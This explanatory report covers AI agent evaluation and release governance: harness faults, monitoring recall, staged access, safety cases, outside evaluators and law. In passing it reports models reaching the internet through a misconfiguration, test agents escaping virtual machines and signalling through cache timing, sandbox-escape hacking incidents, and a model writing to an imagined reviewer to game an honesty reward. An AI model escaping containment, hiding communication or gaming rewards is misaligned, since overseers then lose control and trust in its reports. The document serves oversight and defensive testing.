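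*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports an audit of a widely used agent benchmark in which the researchers treated the harness itself as the software under test. They found a case where a change in the harness looked like a change in the agent. This can easily happen because the harness controls details such as the language a simulated user speaks.

Testers can catch many of these faults with a dry run on an earlier snapshot. Anthropic's 24-hour review did not include one. A dry run should cover scoring, monitoring and reading the results as well as the runs themselves. It should also use as many simultaneous agents as the real review, because some faults appear only under heavy load.

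During both the dry run and the review, the testers can mix in tasks with known answers. A correct solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. For a test of behaviour, they can include an older model that is known to misbehave in the same scenarios. If it behaves perfectly, the harness has probably broken. These checks should continue throughout the review, since the harness can break partway through.

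Crashed and empty runs need particular care in behavioural tests because they can look like good behaviour. An agent whose tools never loaded will not delete anyone's files, and a careless scorer will record the run as clean. Losing 174 of 3,000 runs (5.8%) to crashes matters little if the crashes are spread evenly, but if all 174 are among the 300 longest runs, the testers have lost more than half their evidence about long jobs. Testers should therefore count crashed and empty runs by task and by length.

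Testers can check the network by trying to reach public addresses from inside the sandbox before the runs begin, and software can repeat the check during the runs. This would probably have exposed the open connection in the Claude hacking incidents, but not the route through the package server in OpenAI's ExploitGym test. Testers therefore also have to check every machine the sandbox can reach.

People should read some transcripts chosen at random, including ones that no monitor flagged. In its most important checks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent tens of hours reading transcripts. It chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. It found few important cases that the scoring had missed and no sign that a model had deliberately altered scores.

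Reading 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts without finding a missed case gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% contain one. In a set of 30,000, there could still be almost 300 missed cases. Random reading is therefore a good way to find a broken tool or a misleading instruction that affects many runs, but a poor way to find rare misbehaviour.

Finally, a second team can repeat part of the test, preferably with its own computers and its own harness, since a shared harness would reproduce the same faults. The two teams' scores will differ somewhat by chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting that makes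 a model's choice of words most predictable.

If each team's result has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two teams using equally good equipment would differ by more than about four points one time in 20. A gap of two points is therefore no cause for concern, but a gap of ten needs an explanation. If the behaviour is so rare that both teams will probably see none, the rerun can't confirm its rate, but it can still show whether both harnesses detect the planted cases.

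### A record to accompany a clean result

A reviewer could ask for a one-page record with any claim that testers found no sign of a behaviour. The example below uses invented figures for a coding agent that might delete files outside its task:

| What the record should state | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The release snapshot, with the scaffold and instructions that customers will use |
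| Source of the tasks | 30,000 different tasks, adapted from recent staff sessions |
| Valid runs | 28,500, after excluding 1,200 crashed and 300 empty runs |
| Evidence that the tests can provoke the behaviour | An older model deleted files in 40 of 1,000 runs |
| Evaluation awareness | Found in 12% of test transcripts and 1% of real sessions |
| Recall, including any filter | People received 43 of 50 planted cases (86%) |
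| Random reading | 300 unflagged transcripts, with no missed case |
| Harness checks | Dry run found two faults, both repaired; known-answer tasks gave the right results; no outside connection |
| Second team | 3,000 runs on a separate harness, with no case |
| Highest plausible rate | About one in 8,200 runs on tasks like these |

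## Rules for deciding on a release

A company can widen access to a model in steps instead of deciding once whether to release it, and demand stronger evidence as mistakes become harder to undo.

### Four stages of access

The table shows how this could work for a new model that acts as an agent. It is a proposal based on the cases from 2025 and 2026, not any company's policy.

| Stage | Evidence that opens it | What stops it | Can the company undo it? |
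|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted testing by a few people | A sandbox that withstands escape attempts, and a monitor that catches planted cases | Contact with any outside system, or a broken monitor | Almost entirely |
| Monitored internal use | Short behavioural tests, including long sessions, with no unexplained serious warning | A serious incident, or flags that nobody has read | Mostly, if staff can restore whatever the model changes |
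| Limited outside access | The full review, on the version partners will use, and an explanation of every serious internal incident | A serious incident, or a partner that cannot monitor the model | Partly |
| General release | Enough valid runs and monitored sessions, an outside assessment and a rehearsed rollback | Harm above a rate set in advance | Access yes, consequences often no |

Mistakes caught early are easy to reverse. In February 2026, while Mythos Preview was still in training, Anthropic noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a snapshot from before the model had learned these habits and lost three days of training. After a release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't withdraw the files the model has published.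 The Frontier Model Forum notes that being able to change a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, not with sudden, severe harm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. Internal deployment can be riskier than its early place suggests, because OpenAI then lets staff connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. A developer should therefore expand a model's permissions separately from its number of users. For example, it may be safer to give fifty people a model that can only read files than to give five people one that can delete them.

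### When staff use counts as a test

Suppose 200 employees each start ten sessions a day with a new model. In 15 working days they produce 30,000 sessions, as many as a large review. If the model does something harmful in one session in 10,000, it will do so three times on average. But if the monitor flags 80% of these cases and people read only half the flags, the company will learn of 1.2 on average and has a 30% chance of learning of none.

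Staff use is a reasonable test only if the company can withstand all three incidents, including those it never hears about, so it has to limit what the model can access. Reviewers also have to read the flags promptly, and a simple rule would suspend new sessions whenever they fall more than a day behind.

OpenAI has shown that people can respond quickly. In September 2026, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

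### Tests that did not run

A developer should treat an incomplete test as missing evidence, never as a pass. Suppose reviewers think a model has a 10% chance of having some fault, and a test would catch that fault 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 2.2%. If the test software crashes, the chance is still 10%, so a company that records the crash as a pass underestimates the risk by a factor of more than four.

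When a test result is missing, the reviewers can repeat the test, find other evidence about the same behaviour, or limit the release to uses the test was not meant to cover. For example, if the test of long sessions broke, the company could release the model as a chatbot but not as an agent. Apollo Research handled missing evidence properly when it said its unfinished work on Claude Opus 4.6 counted neither for nor against the model.

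OpenAI uses the same caution in the system that stops its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job needs the system's permission to keep using a model, and if the system breaks down, it denies every request (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Engineers call this failing closed. A release process fails closed if a test marked "not run" blocks the launch until someone supplies the missing evidence or narrows the release.

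### Criteria, warnings and the power to stop

A developer should write its release criteria before it sees the test results, because people who want to launch can usually find a reason to dismiss a particular failure. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" danger threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

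The Frontier Model Forum says that recording methods and scoring rules in advance makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. But it warns that a rigid plan can be a mistake, because testers often discover a new test's flaws only while running it. The developer can allow changes if it dates and explains each one and reruns the test under the revised plan.

Restrictions also need criteria for ending them. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access, and plans to continue until better safeguards justify a change. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what those safeguards would be. Without a criterion, OpenAI could lift the restriction just because it had become inconvenient.

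Even a written criterion leaves room for judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a threshold is much less useful if only the company that has to act on it decides whether it has been crossed.

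Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The final choice therefore rests with people who also have commercial responsibilities. This is hard to avoid, but stopping a release could require less authority than approving one. For example, any reviewer could be allowed to pause a launch for two days, and only a named executive could end the pause early, with written reasons. Such a pause would have given the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o time to check their suspicion.

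Letting any reviewer pause a launch would cause some needless delays. If 20 reviewers each had a 2% chance of pausing a launch unnecessarily, about a third of launches would have at least one needless pause. If pauses were limited to two days, the average needless delay would be less than a day per launch.

An unexplained warning should block the next stage until someone can reproduce the behaviour and identify its cause. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts similarly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A plausible guess at the cause should not be enough to dismiss a warning. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flagged training tasks as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for too long, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If nobody can explain a warning, the company can keep the model at a level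 of access where the behaviour would do little harm.

### What developers have changed

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known stopping rule. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It reasoned that a pause by one careful developer would do little good if less careful ones carried on.

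The changes Anthropic made in August, after the hacking incidents, are narrower but easier to check. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking now have to commit to several practices:

- Before each evaluation, confirm that the sandbox has no unintended connection. Before the first run, have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
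- Confirm that every task has a solution.
- State limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that the model may find to be false.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic follows the same practices internally, where software also blocks suspected escape attempts before they run. Together, these steps address most of the known causes of the Claude incidents and make testing safer, but they don't set a minimum review length or specify which results would stop a release.

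OpenAI's main change is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces their use to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses using them in decisions about both developing and deploying a model. A safety case has to explain why the tests cover the danger, so a missing test leaves a gap in the argument that a list of passed tests would not show.

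In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before training a new frontier model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure this would be enough but thought full implementation would be a large improvement. Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required researchers to link an approved safety case to every job in which a model acts as an agent. The requirement's effectiveness depends on how well people review the cases. To judge that, outsiders would need to read some of them, including rejected ones.

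OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping because of the September internet breach. Its test agents later found ways to escape the virtual machines that contained them, and a way to communicate by timing a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks for such communication. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found several more vulnerabilities. An outside check of this kind would have been a stronger condition for resuming.

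### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October and OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Their terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
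| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to that subject | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
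| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and staff | No results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

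The Anthropic terms come mostly from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI terms from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the September promise, although customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. OpenAI's arrangements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Talking to employees matters because they know about problems that outsiders wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI also approves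 the members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to work more closely with the assessors. The projects could still be valuable, since Apollo and METR will examine training records that outsiders rarely see. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan to begin another assessment in early 2027 that would cover how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions.

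Good access for evaluators doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That assessment began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

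By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. That review relied only on a company report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. Evaluators with deeper access can reach better conclusions, but readers may have to take more of them on trust.

### What the law requires

Binding rules now require developers to assess risks but largely let them choose how. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, which gives 20 business days as an example of how long testing might take, is voluntary.

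Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part, but the act doesn't require them to use any. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, applies to models released outside the company. It also covers internal use, but only in some cases where a model might get round oversight.

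New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 and further California measures in 2026 have also addressed audits. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only confirmed that a company had followed its own procedure could have approved the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, because the weakness was in the procedure.

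The companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. The accord is not law, and nobody can enforce the pledge in court. OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for its November agreements, so it may have had some influence.

Developers can also face lawsuits over what their models do. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. These are allegations, but a company facing such a case would benefit from a dated record of its tests, warnings and reasons for releasing the model.

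### The case against longer reviews

A developer that tests for four weeks while its competitors test for one may lose customers to less careful companies. According to Anthropic, a company can slow down alone, but slowing the whole field needs coordination and a way to verify it. A common minimum for testing would remove much of the disadvantage. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, but a voluntary body could not bind companies that stayed out.

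A company can review its models for longer without releasing fewer of them. If it releases a model every month and reviews each for four weeks, it can test one while it trains the next. Each model comes out four weeks later, but the company still releases 12 a year. This requires enough testers and computing power for continuous reviews, and a model that fails its review will still cause a gap in releases.

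Delays also postpone benefits, including improvements in safety. Claude Opus 5 scored better on Anthropic's behavioural audit than any earlier Claude model, so a longer review would have left customers using models that scored worse. For most uses, a four-week delay does much less harm than an irreversible leak of private data. The delay does more harm if the model can find software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In that case, the company could give early access to the people who repair the software, under close monitoring, while the review continues.

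Some faults appear only in use, as OpenAI found with its persistent model. This is the best argument against doing all the testing first, but it supports early use on a small scale more than a quick general release. Staff use would also probably miss very rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in a million sessions, the 200 employees in the earlier example would have only a 3% chance of encountering it in their 30,000 sessions. Customers would probably encounter it first, so the company needs monitoring, rollback and people to respond to alerts in place before the launch.
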